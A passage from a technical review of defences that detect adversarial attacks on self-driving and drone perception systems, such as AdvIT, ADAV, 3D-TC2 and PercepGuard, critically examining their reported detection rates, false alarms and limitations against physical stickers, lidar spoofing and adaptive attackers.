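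Xiao and colleagues ignore box labels in this calculation, so the score stays the same if an attack turns a stop sign into a speed limit sign without moving its box. The average also covers only the boxes in the pseudo-frame, so a false sign that appears only in the current frame doesn't lower it. As described, the measure suits hiding attacks but misses the simplest misclassification and appearing attacks. A designer could fix this by requiring the labels to match and counting unmatched boxes in both frames, as Chen and colleagues do when they compare two models.

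### What the tests found

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvIT on object detection, pixel labelling, pose estimation and action recognition, and reported detection rates above 95%. All the attacks were digital, including one that made the pixel-labelling model's output spell out "ICCV 2019", the conference where the team presented the work.

AdvIT also worked when the attacker had altered the earlier frames. In those tests, the ROC-AUC for object detection was at least 0.97 with one earlier frame and 1.00 with five. The attacker had calculated a separate pattern for each frame, and such patterns probably depend on exact pixel positions, which warping disturbs.

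Stronger attacks were harder to detect. When the attacker could change colour values by up to 2 levels in 255, the ROC-AUC for detecting attacks on object detection was 0.98 with one earlier frame. At 32 levels, it was 0.84 with one earlier frame and 0.95 with five. A sticker can change the colours beneath it by far more than 32 levels, though only on part of the image.

The flow doesn't have to be very accurate. In the object-detection tests, using five earlier frames instead of one raised the average error in the pseudo-frames by about half, and AdvIT still detected attacks at least as well.

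The team also tried an adaptive attack that had full access to AdvIT and aimed to fool the model on both the current frame and the pseudo-frames. AdvIT's detection rate stayed almost the same, whereas SCEME missed most adaptive attacks. AdvIT has an advantage because its pseudo-frames consist of older pixels, so an attacker who alters the current frame can affect them only through the flow. Patterns designed to mislead one flow estimator also transferred poorly to others.

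AdvIT took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds to check a frame, which Xiao and colleagues call real time. The fastest version would keep up with a camera that delivers 20 frames a second, or one every 0.05 seconds. The slowest would take as long as eight frames, during which a car at 30 mph travels more than 5 m. Each extra earlier frame requires another flow estimate and another run of the model. Hardware has improved since 2019, but the check must share it with the detector and tracker. *PAT*, a later method for detecting attacks on action recognition, avoids reconstructing frames.

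### A sticker moves with its sign

In the adaptive test, the attacker redesigned only the current frame. A sticker on a stop sign, by contrast, changes every frame that shows the sign and stays in the same place on it.

Suppose the sticker hides the sign from the detector at every distance below 20 m. When the car is 15 m away, the previous frame was taken at about 15.7 m, where the sticker already hid the sign. AdvIT warps that frame into a pseudo-frame, moving the sign and sticker together to their new position. The detector misses the sign in both the pseudo-frame and the current frame, so the outputs agree and AdvIT raises no alarm. Better optical flow doesn't help, because it only reproduces the sticker more accurately.

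This is a serious limitation because AdvIT works best against attacks that are hard to carry out from the roadside. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022) argues that an attacker can't know the scene in advance or calculate a new pattern quickly enough for each frame. It adds that methods for detecting such patterns don't carry over well to printed patches. AdvIT would be more useful against someone who had broken into the car's computer and could alter the camera images directly.

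According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), many safety designs assume that perception errors are brief enough to filter out over time. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested patches on three driving systems built around vision-language models and found that failures lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average. It concludes that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop the attacks.

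That conclusion is sound for a system that accepts any output repeated five times. A check that looks for changes has a better chance, because a failure that lasts seven frames has a beginning and perhaps an end. If an attack works in a share p of frames, independently from one frame to the next, then two neighbouring frames differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

If an attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame, the chance that its outcome changes from one frame to the next is 50% for an attack that works half the time, about 10% for one that works 95% of the time, and zero for one that always works. The check is therefore weakest against the most reliable attacks. Real failures tend to occur in consecutive frames, so changes are even rarer in practice.

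### Catching the moment an attack starts

Many physical attacks don't work at every distance. In the *AdROD* experiment, the detector found the stop sign until the camera was close enough for the patch to take effect. At that moment, AdvIT would compare a frame without a detected sign to pseudo-frames that still had one. If it used five earlier frames at 20 frames a second, the last frame before the attack would drop out of the comparison after a quarter of a second. The detections would then match again, so the system would have to keep a record of the alarm.

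*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, which compares a YOLO detector's output with its output from half a second earlier, without using optical flow. If the mean squared difference passes a threshold, ADAV looks for the pixels that contributed most to the change, covers them with a neutral colour and runs the detector again. It stores the cleaned output for later comparisons, so an attack that ADAV has caught doesn't become part of the baseline.

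ADAV assumes that the first half-second of video contains no attack, or that another method has cleaned it. If ADAV later misses an attack, it stores the wrong output as clean and uses it for comparison half a second afterwards.

Mu tested ADAV on 100 ordinary driving videos and 100 copies with a digital patch that could suppress most or all detections in the scene. For large patches, ADAV flagged 95% of attacked frames, 83% of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was 88%. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 19%, or more than five false alarms a second at the videos' 30 frames a second. For small patches, ADAV flagged only 52% of attacked frames.

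Mu argues that false alarms matter less here because ADAV often finds no suspicious pixels to cover and leaves the image unchanged. The detector's score on clean video fell only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its score under attack rose from 0.22 to 0.36. However, the patches appeared suddenly partway through the videos, whereas a patch beside the road usually grows gradually as the car approaches. A sticker that hides one sign would also change the output much less than a patch that removes every object.

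A sticker may also work from the moment the sign is large enough to detect. The detector then never finds the sign, so there is no change to catch.

Appearing attacks are even harder to detect. A false stop sign is absent in one frame and present in the next, but so is every real sign when it first comes into range. A check that raised an alarm at each new sign would be useless. It could exempt signs that first appear far away and grow larger, but a printed poster does that too. Comparing frames is better suited to the Tesla experiment with the digital billboard, where the stop sign appeared at close range and vanished within a second. Even there, the check must allow for electronic speed limit signs, which change while cars approach.

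### Why ordinary driving causes disagreement

Nearby objects can move a long way across the image between frames. If a sign is 3 m to the side of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, its horizontal distance from the centre of the image is 3,000 pixels divided by its distance ahead in metres. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car travels 0.67 m per frame. From one frame to the next, a sign 20 m ahead moves about 5 pixels across the image, while a sign 5 m ahead moves about 93 pixels and becomes 15% larger. Flow estimates are generally less reliable for such large movements, and motion blur makes them worse.

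ADAV does not use flow to correct for movement, and ordinary driving changes the output considerably. The mean squared difference between two clean frames half a second apart averaged 25.5, compared with 46.9 when a patch had appeared in between. More than half of the difference under attack could therefore come from normal changes in the scene.

Occlusion causes a different problem. If a van drives in front of a stop sign, the sign is visible in the earlier frame but hidden in the current one. Warping can't reliably remove the sign, because the earlier frame may not contain the pixels of the van's side that should cover it. The pseudo-frame may then contain a sign that the detector correctly doesn't find in the current frame. When the van moves on, the detector may find a sign in the current frame that is missing from the pseudo-frame.

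Detections also vary between frames without any attack. If a detector finds a distant sign in 60% of frames, independently each time, its results for neighbouring frames differ 48% of the time, almost as often as under an attack that works half the time. Small objects cause much of this instability. In *Weighted Average Precision*, Li and Velipasalar (2020) found that most of the differences between a detector's outputs for an image and a slightly altered copy came from small objects, so they gave small boxes less weight. This should reduce false alarms, but it also makes the check less sensitive to distant signs.

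Li and Velipasalar use feature squeezing, which compares the detector's output on each frame with its output on a copy in fewer colours. They raise an alarm only if the two outputs disagree for longer than the tracker would keep a lost object. This check could catch a sticker that is present in every frame, since it doesn't depend on an earlier clean frame, but it might miss one that fools the detector equally well in fewer colours. The tests used digital attacks, so they don't show how often that would happen.

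An attacker can also target the flow estimate. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Attacking Optical Flow* that a patch covering less than 1% of an image could badly disturb neural flow estimators, and they placed a printed version in real scenes. Classical flow methods were robust to these attacks. In AdvIT, a badly distorted flow estimate would probably distort the pseudo-frame and cause a false alarm. Hiding an attack on the detector would be harder, because the attacker would have to distort the flow so that the two outputs agreed. But false alarms may be enough for an attacker who only wants drivers to stop trusting AdvIT's alarms.

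Removing suspicious patches before estimating the flow is not a reliable solution. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested two such defences with a wide range of flow methods. The defences made the flow less accurate on ordinary scenes and made every method except FlowNetC less robust to patches.

### Learning consistency from several cameras

AdvIT and ADAV compare a model's detections, but some newer driving systems go directly from camera images to steering and braking and may not output any bounding boxes. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate network to check the images themselves. The network takes in the current and previous frames from three cameras with overlapping views.

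AD² first reduces each image to a list of 64 numbers. A transformer, a type of network that compares all the items in a sequence with one another, then combines the three views, and a second transformer combines the results for the two frames. Finally, AD² labels the input as normal or as one of three attacks: Poltergeist, which uses sound to blur the camera image; SNAL, which digitally adds ghost objects; or ESIA, which uses electromagnetic interference to put coloured strips across the image.

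These attacks can be dangerous even when they are brief. In the CARLA simulator, a driving system called Transfuser completed a route with a perfect score of 100. The score fell to 0.1 when Poltergeist blurred every frame, and to 36 when it blurred only one frame in 11, or about two a second.

AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. CyberDet, an earlier detector that the team trained for comparison, reached 98.1%. AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card, so speed is not an obstacle. It raised no false alarms on the 1,780 normal samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.17%, or one every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second.

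AD² may not have got this result by checking consistency. Each sample's label depended only on the current frame. Samples with an attack in both frames counted as attacks, even if nothing had changed between them. Samples with an attack only in the previous frame counted as normal, despite the change. A rule that looked only for differences over time would get many of these wrong. AD² may instead have learned to recognise blur, ghost objects and coloured strips, which would help against those attacks but less against new ones.

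Sahu and colleagues trained and tested AD² on the same three attacks, though on different routes, and didn't test it against attackers who knew about it. They argue that an adaptive attack would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That argument doesn't apply to stickers, which they didn't test. A sticker on a sign also looks much the same to two cameras a short distance apart, so comparing their images may not reveal it.

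### Predicting a lidar scan without using it

AdvIT uses the current frame to estimate the flow, which gives an attacker some influence over the pseudo-frame. A check can avoid this by predicting the current frame from earlier frames alone. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) does this for lidar with a system called 3D-TC2. The system is meant to detect attacks that send false laser returns to a car's lidar to create a ghost object just ahead.

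3D-TC2 uses a neural network, MotionNet, to predict an overhead map of the scene from the previous 20 scans. The map is a grid whose cells have labels such as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or background. An ordinary lidar detector finds objects in the current scan, and 3D-TC2 places each detected box on the map and counts the labels of the cells inside it. If the most common label differs from the detector's, 3D-TC2 raises an alarm. For example, if the detector reports a car in a box with 30 background cells and 10 vehicle cells, 3D-TC2 treats the car as a possible ghost.

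You et al. added ghosts to 362 scans from recorded drives, with each ghost appearing in only one scan, and tested two lidar detectors. The table shows the share of ghosts that 3D-TC2 caught among those that fooled the detector, and how well MotionNet's map matched genuine objects up to 8 m ahead.

| Object | Ghosts caught, PointPillars detector | Ghosts caught, SECOND detector | Cells in genuine objects' boxes with the right label |
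|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% | 85–86% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% | 56–58% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% | 1–3% |

The researchers attribute the weak results for pedestrians and cyclists to MotionNet, which classifies only about 77% and 19% of them correctly. The 95% for cyclists is misleading on its own. If almost none of the cells in real cyclists' boxes have the right label, 3D-TC2 is likely to treat many of those cyclists as ghosts too, which could be worse for a car than missing a ghost.

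The whole system processed 41 scans a second, and the comparison took 5 milliseconds, so speed is less of a problem than the quality of the prediction. A prediction made from earlier scans can't include a child who steps out from behind a parked van, so an object that doesn't appear in those scans may still be real.

You et al. describe an attacker with full knowledge of the system, but they tested only ghosts that lasted one scan. At about 20 scans a second, a ghost that persisted for one second would appear in all 20 scans that MotionNet uses, and MotionNet might then predict it as if it were a real car. The researchers left such attacks for future work. They also expect 3D-TC2 to miss an object that an attacker has hidden from the start, because nothing in the earlier scans or the current one would lead the system to predict it.

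## Checking whether an object moves as its label implies

AdvIT does not flag a sticker that hides a sign in every frame, and 3D-TC2 may not flag a ghost object that has been there for a second. But the longer a detector labels a car as a person, the longer the record of how that supposed person moves. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a check that uses this record. PercepGuard classifies an object from its track and raises an alarm if the result differs from the detector's label.

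PercepGuard never receives the image, so it works the same way whether the false label comes from a sticker, a projector or a screen. It is designed against misclassification attacks. The main example is a car that the detector labels as a person, which could make the vehicle behind it brake hard on a motorway.

### From a track to a class

In dashboard camera video, the bounding boxes of cars and pedestrians differ in shape and movement. A car's box is usually wide, and it often stays near the centre of the image because the ego vehicle is following the car. A pedestrian's box is tall and narrow. It starts near the centre when the person is far away and drifts to one side as the ego vehicle approaches. In American recordings, more pedestrians appear on the right, where the pavement is closer to the ego vehicle. Man and colleagues therefore recommend at least some further training before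 a network trained on American roads is used in Britain.

PercepGuard describes each box by its centre, height and width, b = (x, y, h, w). It passes the boxes one at a time to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a network that keeps a running summary of a sequence. With each new box, the LSTM updates the summary and chooses a class:

new summary: g_t = R(b_t, g_{t−1})

class from motion: c′_t = the class with the highest confidence in C(g_t)

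alarm if t ≥ 5 and c′_t ≠ c

Here R is the update step, C is a final layer that turns the summary into a confidence for each class, and c is the detector's label. If C gives 78% for "car" and 5% for "person" while the detector's label is "person", PercepGuard raises an alarm. It stores only the latest summary for each object, so it does one small calculation per object in each frame.

PercepGuard needs at least five frames, a minimum chosen from a test in which accuracy levelled off after four or five. The researchers say five frames take 0.17 seconds with a camera that records 30 frames a second. But the recordings they used have five frames a second, so five frames span 0.8 seconds. At 30 frames a second, objects move only a sixth as far between frames, and a network trained on the slower recordings may not recognise their tracks. A car could pass only every sixth frame to PercepGuard,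 but it would have to wait 0.8 seconds, in which it travels almost 11 m at 30 mph. A false stop sign shown on a digital billboard for half a second would be gone by then.

### A "person" ahead at 40 mph

Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 m behind a car, and both are travelling at 40 mph. The car is 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, its bounding box is 90 pixels wide and 75 high, and it stays that size because the distance doesn't change.

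An attack then makes the detector label the car as a person. A real person standing in the road 20 m ahead would have a box about 85 pixels high. Over five frames at five frames a second, the ego vehicle would cover 14.3 m, and the person's box would grow to about 300 pixels. The car's box doesn't grow, and is wider than it is high. The LSTM classifies the track as a car, so PercepGuard raises an alarm.

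An adaptive attacker can use a pattern that changes both the box and the label. If the detector draws a box 30 pixels wide and 75 high, the track looks like that of a person standing in front of a stationary vehicle. The check can't rule this out from the four box numbers, because they describe only the object's motion relative to the camera.

The ego vehicle's speed can reveal a false label. Man and colleagues add the vehicle's three-dimensional velocity to each box, giving the LSTM seven numbers per frame, and then add the object's velocity relative to the vehicle, for a total of ten. If the vehicle is traveling at 40 mph and an object labeled as a person stays at a constant distance from it, their relative velocity is zero, so the supposed person must also be moving at 40 mph. The LSTM learns from training examples which combinations of box, ego speed and relative speed belong to each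 class, rather than using a rule about how fast people can run. No pedestrian in normal traffic keeps a constant distance from a car at 40 mph.

Ego speed is especially informative about objects fixed to the ground. If such an object's box grows from height h₁ to h₂ while the car drives s metres towards it, the remaining distance is

d = s × h₁/(h₂ − h₁)

If a box grows from 40 to 60 pixels while the car drives 10 m towards a stationary object, the object is now 20 m away and, at the same focal length, 1.2 m high. If the box doesn't grow, the formula has no solution, so the object is not fixed to the ground. PercepGuard doesn't calculate this distance, but an LSTM that receives both the boxes and the ego speed has the information to learn the relation.

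The relative velocity adds less because the boxes already contain much of the same information. When a box grows by 10%, the distance to the object has fallen by about 9%, whatever the object's size.

### Results on recorded and simulated drives

The first tests used BDD100K and five classes: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. The LSTM chose the wrong class for 5% of benign tracks, which is the false positive rate. This rate is per tracked object, so a car that passes 40 objects a minute would get two false alarms a minute.

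The rate could be higher on the road, for two reasons. PercepGuard compares the classes again at every frame after the fourth, so it has many chances to raise an alarm on a long track. The team also used the dataset's correct boxes to link YOLO's detections into tracks, whereas a real tracker sometimes confuses two objects that pass close to each other and combines their tracks. The combined track may not fit either label.

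The researchers digitally added square patterns designed to make YOLO label a car as a person. The patterns measured 20, 40 or 60 pixels on each side, in images of 416 by 416 pixels. The researchers repeated the adaptive attack with the largest pattern on tracks from the Carla simulator, where they had speed data for the ego vehicle and the objects. In the table, an attack succeeds if it changes the label and PercepGuard raises no alarm.

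| Data | Attacker | Label changed | Detected | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, boxes only | Unaware, 60-pixel pattern | 92.94% | 100% | 0% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Adaptive, 20-pixel pattern | 73.25% | 98.74% | 0.9% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Adaptive, 40-pixel pattern | 80.49% | 90.33% | 7.8% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Adaptive, 60-pixel pattern | 87.60% | 85.67% | 12.6% |
| Carla, boxes and speeds | Adaptive, camera only | 88.76% | 99.35% | 0.6% |
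| Carla, boxes and speeds | Adaptive, camera and lidar | 89.90% | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Carla, boxes and speeds | Adaptive, camera and speed sensor | 90.47% | 85.26% | 13.3% |
| Carla, boxes and speeds | Adaptive, all three sensors | 90.85% | 72.74% | 24.8% |

When attackers didn't know about PercepGuard, it detected 99.63% of their attacks with the smallest pattern and all of their attacks with the two larger ones. Their patterns changed the label but left the box shaped like a car.

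Adaptive attackers succeeded more often as the pattern grew, reaching about one attempt in eight with the largest pattern. Man and colleagues point out that this pattern is big enough to cover the whole back of most cars in BDD100K. It still changed the bounding box's shape more than its position, because the attacker can alter only the part of the image that shows the car.

The researchers compare the 85.67% on BDD100K with the 99.35% on Carla and attribute the improvement to the speed data. But the tests also differ in that Carla is a simulator and its LSTM had three classes instead of five. With fewer classes, each one covers a wider range of motion, so the results could differ even without the speeds. The paper doesn't give a result for adaptive attacks on Carla with the boxes alone, which would have shown whether the speed data caused the improvement.

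The results for compromised sensors are better evidence, because they use the same data and inputs throughout. When the attacker could also falsify the lidar's relative velocity, detection fell by 1.5 percentage points. Falsifying the ego speed lowered it by 14 points. PercepGuard therefore depends heavily on the ego speed, which is also the harder of the two to falsify. According to Man and colleagues, the known attack on a speed sensor requires equipment within a few centimetres of the vehicle.

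When all three sensors were compromised, PercepGuard detected 72.74% of attacks, a lower rate than it achieved on BDD100K without any speed data. Every extra input gives an attacker something else to alter, so more evidence helps only while most of it is genuine. The researchers consider this attack extremely difficult because an attacker would have to falsify data from three sensors in coordination.

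### The figures in the abstract

Man and colleagues report in their abstract "a FPR of 5% and a TPR of 99% against adaptive attacks". These figures come from different datasets, and no single version of PercepGuard in the paper achieved both. The 5% is the false positive rate on BDD100K, where PercepGuard detected 86% of adaptive attacks with the largest pattern. The 99% is the true positive rate on Carla, where the false positive rate was about 8%, with or without the speed data.

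Man and colleagues attribute the extra false positives on Carla to YOLO, which had learned from real photographs and drew less accurate boxes on simulated images. An LSTM trained on Carla and tested on the real recordings in BDD100K still had a false positive rate of 17%, which suggests that the rate on a real road would be above 8% even with more accurate boxes. With the smallest pattern, this LSTM detected 92% of unaware attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. The researchers suggest training first on large amounts of simulated data and then on a smaller set of real recordings.

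A second discrepancy appears in attacks on a much larger area. The team simulated a projector strong enough to alter more than half of the image, everything except the sky, which gives the attacker room to move the box as well as reshape it. PercepGuard detected only 42.35% of these attacks on BDD100K without speed data, but 96.91% on Carla with the speeds.

The paper defines the attack success rate as

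success = share of labels changed × (1 − share detected)

On BDD100K the attack changed 88.08% of labels, so the success rate should be 0.8808 × 0.5765, or 50.8%, but the paper reports 62.7%. For Carla the formula gives 2.8%, but the paper reports 1.9%. The other success rates in the table above agree with the formula, so at least one number in each of these two rows is probably a misprint. For 62.7% to be right, the detection rate on BDD100K would have to be about 29% instead of 42%. With either success rate, at least half the attempts succeed when the attacker can alter most of the scene and PercepGuard has only the boxes.

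Man and colleagues also searched for the smallest changes an attacker could make to the boxes to get the LSTM to choose a different class, using 181 tracks of ten boxes each. In over 87% of the tracks, the altered boxes had an IoU of 50% or less with the originals. A 40-by-40-pixel box reaches that level when it shifts sideways by about 13 pixels, a third of its width. Small errors in a box are therefore unlikely to change the class, which helps limit false alarms but also means that small malicious shifts can pass unnoticed.

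### Driving behind a screen

The team also tested PercepGuard on real vehicles. They displayed images on a 40-inch monitor mounted on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashboard camera, in a campus car park by day and night and on a campus street at night. In other trials, a projector on the following car's dashboard cast the images onto the truck. Some images were photographs of people or stop signs, and others were patterns designed to make YOLO label the truck as a person. The team counted an attack as effective if it caused a false label in three consecutive frames. People drove both vehicles, and the researchers analysed the video afterwards.

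PercepGuard, trained on Carla and supplied with the car's speed from GPS, detected 43 of 45 effective attacks. The two it missed were photographs of people on the monitor. In both cases, the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

Man and colleagues say that a human driver could deal with such failures in time because the vehicles are so slow. This is fair if the driver is attentive, and braking for a false person at 2 mph does little harm in any case. But the misses show that ego speed is limited as evidence, because a car and a person can move in the same way in a traffic jam. PercepGuard then relies mainly on the shape of the box.

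The trials provide less evidence about adaptive attackers. PercepGuard detected every adaptive pattern, but the published percentages suggest that only about six of these attacks changed the label. The real display's vibration, glare and imperfect colours also made the boxes jump around, so the adaptive patterns produced less natural tracks than in simulation. A better display might not have this problem. The researchers estimate that the patterns that worked best in simulation would require a 120-inch screen costing perhaps $40,000. They give no estimate for printed patterns, which could be much cheaper.

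The LSTM missed two of 45 attacks, so its true miss rate could be as high as 15%. The paper gives no false positive rate for these drives, so we can't tell from them how often the same LSTM would raise a false alarm when the car is behind an ordinary truck.

### Compared with SCEME

A single frame often can't reveal a false label that fits the scene. If the detector labels a car in the middle of the road as a person, SCEME, which compares each region with the rest of the image, may not flag it, since people do cross roads. PercepGuard can use the next few frames. A person crossing the road would move sideways while the ego vehicle waits, but the mislabelled car stays in the middle of the image while the ego vehicle drives.

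Man and colleagues compared the two checks on BDD100K, using digital attacks that relabelled cars as people. Because SCEME doesn't work with YOLO, they ran both with Faster R-CNN. SCEME checks one frame at a time, so they assessed each whole track by either the share of frames SCEME flagged or the longest run of flagged frames.

PercepGuard detected 98% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 5%. A second version, which raises an alarm when the LSTM's confidence in the detector's label falls below an adjustable threshold, achieved a better balance of detections and false alarms than SCEME. SCEME's performance fell and then rose as the number of objects in the scene increased, as it had in its original tests. PercepGuard's performance stayed about the same because it needs only the object's own track, which makes it better suited to an empty road.

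These attacks targeted only the detector. The closest comparison under adaptive attack comes from separate experiments. SCEME missed most adaptive attacks that could alter the whole image. PercepGuard missed 58% of adaptive attacks that could alter everything but the sky, and 14% of those confined to the largest pattern. The datasets, attacks and false positive rates all differ, so the size of the gap between the two checks means little, but both do much worse when the attacker controls most of the image.

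The two kinds of evidence also work together. The team gave an LSTM SCEME's description of an object over five frames instead of the object's boxes. The LSTM detected 98% of 200 attacked tracks, with a false positive rate of 3%. The useful part of the description was r, the features of the region itself. When the LSTM used the gates, which record how the surroundings affected the region, it chose the right class less than 40% of the time.

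### All traffic signs are one class

The BDD100K tests included no traffic signs. The Carla version has three classes: vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs. If an attack makes the detector read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, both labels belong to the same class, so PercepGuard finds no mismatch. The paper's motivating attacks include a stop sign misread as a yield sign, but none of its experiments tested an attack that makes the detector misread one sign as another.

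Man and colleagues argue that broad classes are enough for safety, since cars, buses and trucks move similarly and pose similar dangers. This is reasonable for vehicles, but broad classes aren't enough for signs, because a car has to stop at some signs and not at others.

Giving each type of sign its own class would hardly help, because stop signs and speed limit signs both stand on posts beside the road, and their boxes grow and drift outwards in the same way. With the ego speed as an input, an LSTM might learn that cars slow down as they approach stop signs, but a car that misreads the stop sign doesn't slow down, so the track fits the false label. The ego speed is useful evidence about an object's motion only if the label hasn't already influenced that speed.

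PercepGuard can still tell signs from other objects by their motion. A picture of a stop sign on the back of a moving van can stay the same distance from the car behind, whereas a sign on a post gets closer as the car approaches. PercepGuard flagged every effective attack of this kind in the road trials, although, judging by the percentages, there were probably only about three. Some real signs also move, such as those on school buses, so an alarm doesn't prove that there was an attack.

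The posters that Ma and colleagues used to create false signs are a harder case because they stand still beside the road, as a sign would. The ego vehicle's speed makes it possible to estimate an object's real height, so an oversized poster might have a track that doesn't fit a sign, but the track of a poster the size of a normal sign would fit.

PercepGuard cannot detect hiding attacks because they leave no label or boxes to check. Man and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing the camera's detections with lidar instead.

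### Whether the defence is universal

Several of the same researchers have since called this approach "A Universal Defense Against Attacks on Autonomous Systems" in the subtitle of *Spatiotemporal Consistency* (Muller, Wang and colleagues, 2025). PercepGuard's results support this claim as far as the method of attack is concerned. It detected attacks that used photographs, optimized patterns, monitors and projectors, and it worked with two very different detectors, without being adapted to each attack.

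PercepGuard checks for labels that don't fit an object's motion. Two other groups have tested it against attacks that change an object's bounding box but not its label.

The first comes from drones that follow a person. Such a drone keeps its distance by keeping the person's bounding box the same size, so if the tracker draws the box too small, the drone moves closer. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) caused this error with a pattern printed on an umbrella. They then ran PercepGuard's published LSTM on the last ten boxes and counted an alarm whenever the LSTM classified them as anything other than "pedestrian".

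The LSTM raised an alarm in 0.7% of benign cases and 60.7% of cases with the basic attack. Against a version of the attack designed to keep the boxes consistent, the rate fell to an average of 2.8% across four trackers, with no alarms on one of them. This version was still about as effective as the basic attack at shrinking the box.

PercepGuard was designed for cars, and Xie and colleagues gave it only the boxes, without the drone's speed, so this test put it at some disadvantage. The speed might not have helped much, though. If the drone flies forward at 5 m/s while the box stays the same size, the person appears to be running away at 5 m/s. People can run that fast, so the motion fits the correct label, "person".

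The PercepGuard team had already developed *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), which validates an object by the parts inside its bounding box. For a person, it estimates the positions of the limbs and tests whether they move as a person's would. The team reports that adaptive attackers need changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on trackers.

VOGUES did better than PercepGuard against FlyTrap, but it often raised false alarms when people held umbrellas. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it raised an alarm in 88.8% of cases with the basic attack and 52.4% with the consistent one. It also raised an alarm in 66.3% of cases in which the person held an ordinary umbrella, compared with 3.7% without one. An umbrella hides much of the body, so the limbs are hard to estimate. At this setting, a harmless umbrella was more likely to trigger an alarm than the consistent attack was.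 Xie and colleagues rebuilt an unreleased part of VOGUES and adapted the system from tracking many objects to tracking one, so the original might perform differently.

The second attack targets trajectory prediction, a self-driving system's forecast of where other road users will go. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) placed ordinary objects, such as pieces of cardboard, near a parked car. The objects distorted the box that the lidar detector drew around the car, and the system predicted that the car would pull out. In tests on recorded scenes, the predicted path crossed the attacked vehicle's planned path in up to 63% of cases. The planner often braked, accelerated or changed lanes suddenly in response.

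PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes (1%). The detector correctly labelled the object as a car, so there was no false label to find. The attack usually moved the box by less than a metre, too little to make a car's track look like a pedestrian's.

The attack did leave a different trace. The parked car's heading, the direction in which it seemed to point, changed abruptly and sometimes reversed from one frame to the next. Lou and colleagues therefore tested the heading against the way a car steers. For a car with speed v, wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) and maximum steering angle θ, the heading can change in a time Δt by at most

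Δh = v × Δt × tan(θ)/L

The check used a wheelbase of 2.5 m and a steering angle of 1 radian (57°), so a car moving at 1 m/s could turn by no more than 18° in half a second. If the heading changed by more than the limit in at least two frames, the check flagged the scene and replaced the suspect values with predicted ones.

This check flagged 178 of the 400 scenes and reduced the share of predicted collisions from 40% to 25%. It did much better than PercepGuard because it tested the quantity that the attack disturbed, but it still missed more than half the scenes. Lidar detectors sometimes reverse a parked car's heading without any attack, so the check would also need to be tested for false alarms on ordinary traffic.

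A universal defence would have to check every property the planner uses, including the label, size, position, speed and heading. The results so far suggest that checking one property does little to verify the others, so each needs its own test.

### Measuring motion with a different sensor

PercepGuard gets both the label and the boxes from the camera, so one pattern can falsify both. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) instead uses a camera to classify vessels and radar to measure their motion. It studies ports and shore installations, where an uncrewed vessel carrying explosives might approach disguised as a fishing boat or pleasure craft. Someone who has disguised the vessel can't easily falsify the radar track, so they have to make the vessel move like the class it imitates.

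PercepGuard learns normal motion from labelled examples of every class, but no public collection of tracks from hostile vessels exists, so Reifschneider set limits from benign traffic alone. One check raises an alarm if a vessel is unusually fast for its class, and the other if it approaches the protected site unusually quickly. The limits vary by class, because a speed that is normal for a passenger ferry may be suspicious for a sailing boat.

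He tested them on simulated attacks, each made of a real vessel's recorded track followed by a computer-generated approach. When vessels labelled as pleasure craft headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots from within 4 nautical miles, the approach check detected 94% to 95% of the attacks and the speed check about 12%. Pleasure craft often travel at 20 knots, but they rarely head straight for a port installation at that speed. When the vessels took a slower, indirect path, the two checks together detected only 27%, though the defenders then had more time to notice them by other means.

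Together, the checks raised false alarms on 4.9% of all benign encounters and 12.3% of those with pleasure craft, the class that a fast disguised vessel is most likely to imitate. These rates come from one week of American ship-tracking data, used in place of radar data. The study included no field trials, and its simulated vessels changed speed instantly, which real ones can't do.

Reifschneider also measured how much the camera's label contributed. When he replaced the separate limits for each class with one shared limit, the approach check's detection rate for pleasure craft at 15 to 20 knots fell by only 3 to 5 percentage points, because most of these attacks were suspicious whatever the vessel looked like. The label mattered more for slow classes. The approach check detected all nine simulated attacks by supposed sailing boats when they had their own limit and none with the shared limit,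 though the nine attacks came from only five recorded trips.

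## Combining checks across the scene and watching the vehicle's own motion

PercepGuard tests only whether an object's motion fits its label. Two systems presented at the same security conference in 2024 are meant to cover more. PhySense combines several kinds of evidence about every object in the scene. VisionGuard monitors how the ego vehicle moves and uses no evidence about objects.

### What PhySense measures

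*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that uses physical evidence to work out its own label for each detected object, and raises an alarm if this label differs from the detector's. PhySense does not use the detector's label as evidence when it assesses a new object, unlike KEMLP, the system of weighted rules for signs, which includes the classifier's answer in its evidence.

The first step is to place everything in three dimensions. A neural network estimates a 3D box around each object from the camera images. The box gives the object's size, and the average of its eight corners gives its position. From the positions c₀, c₁ and c₂ in the current frame and the two before it, PhySense calculates the acceleration along each axis:

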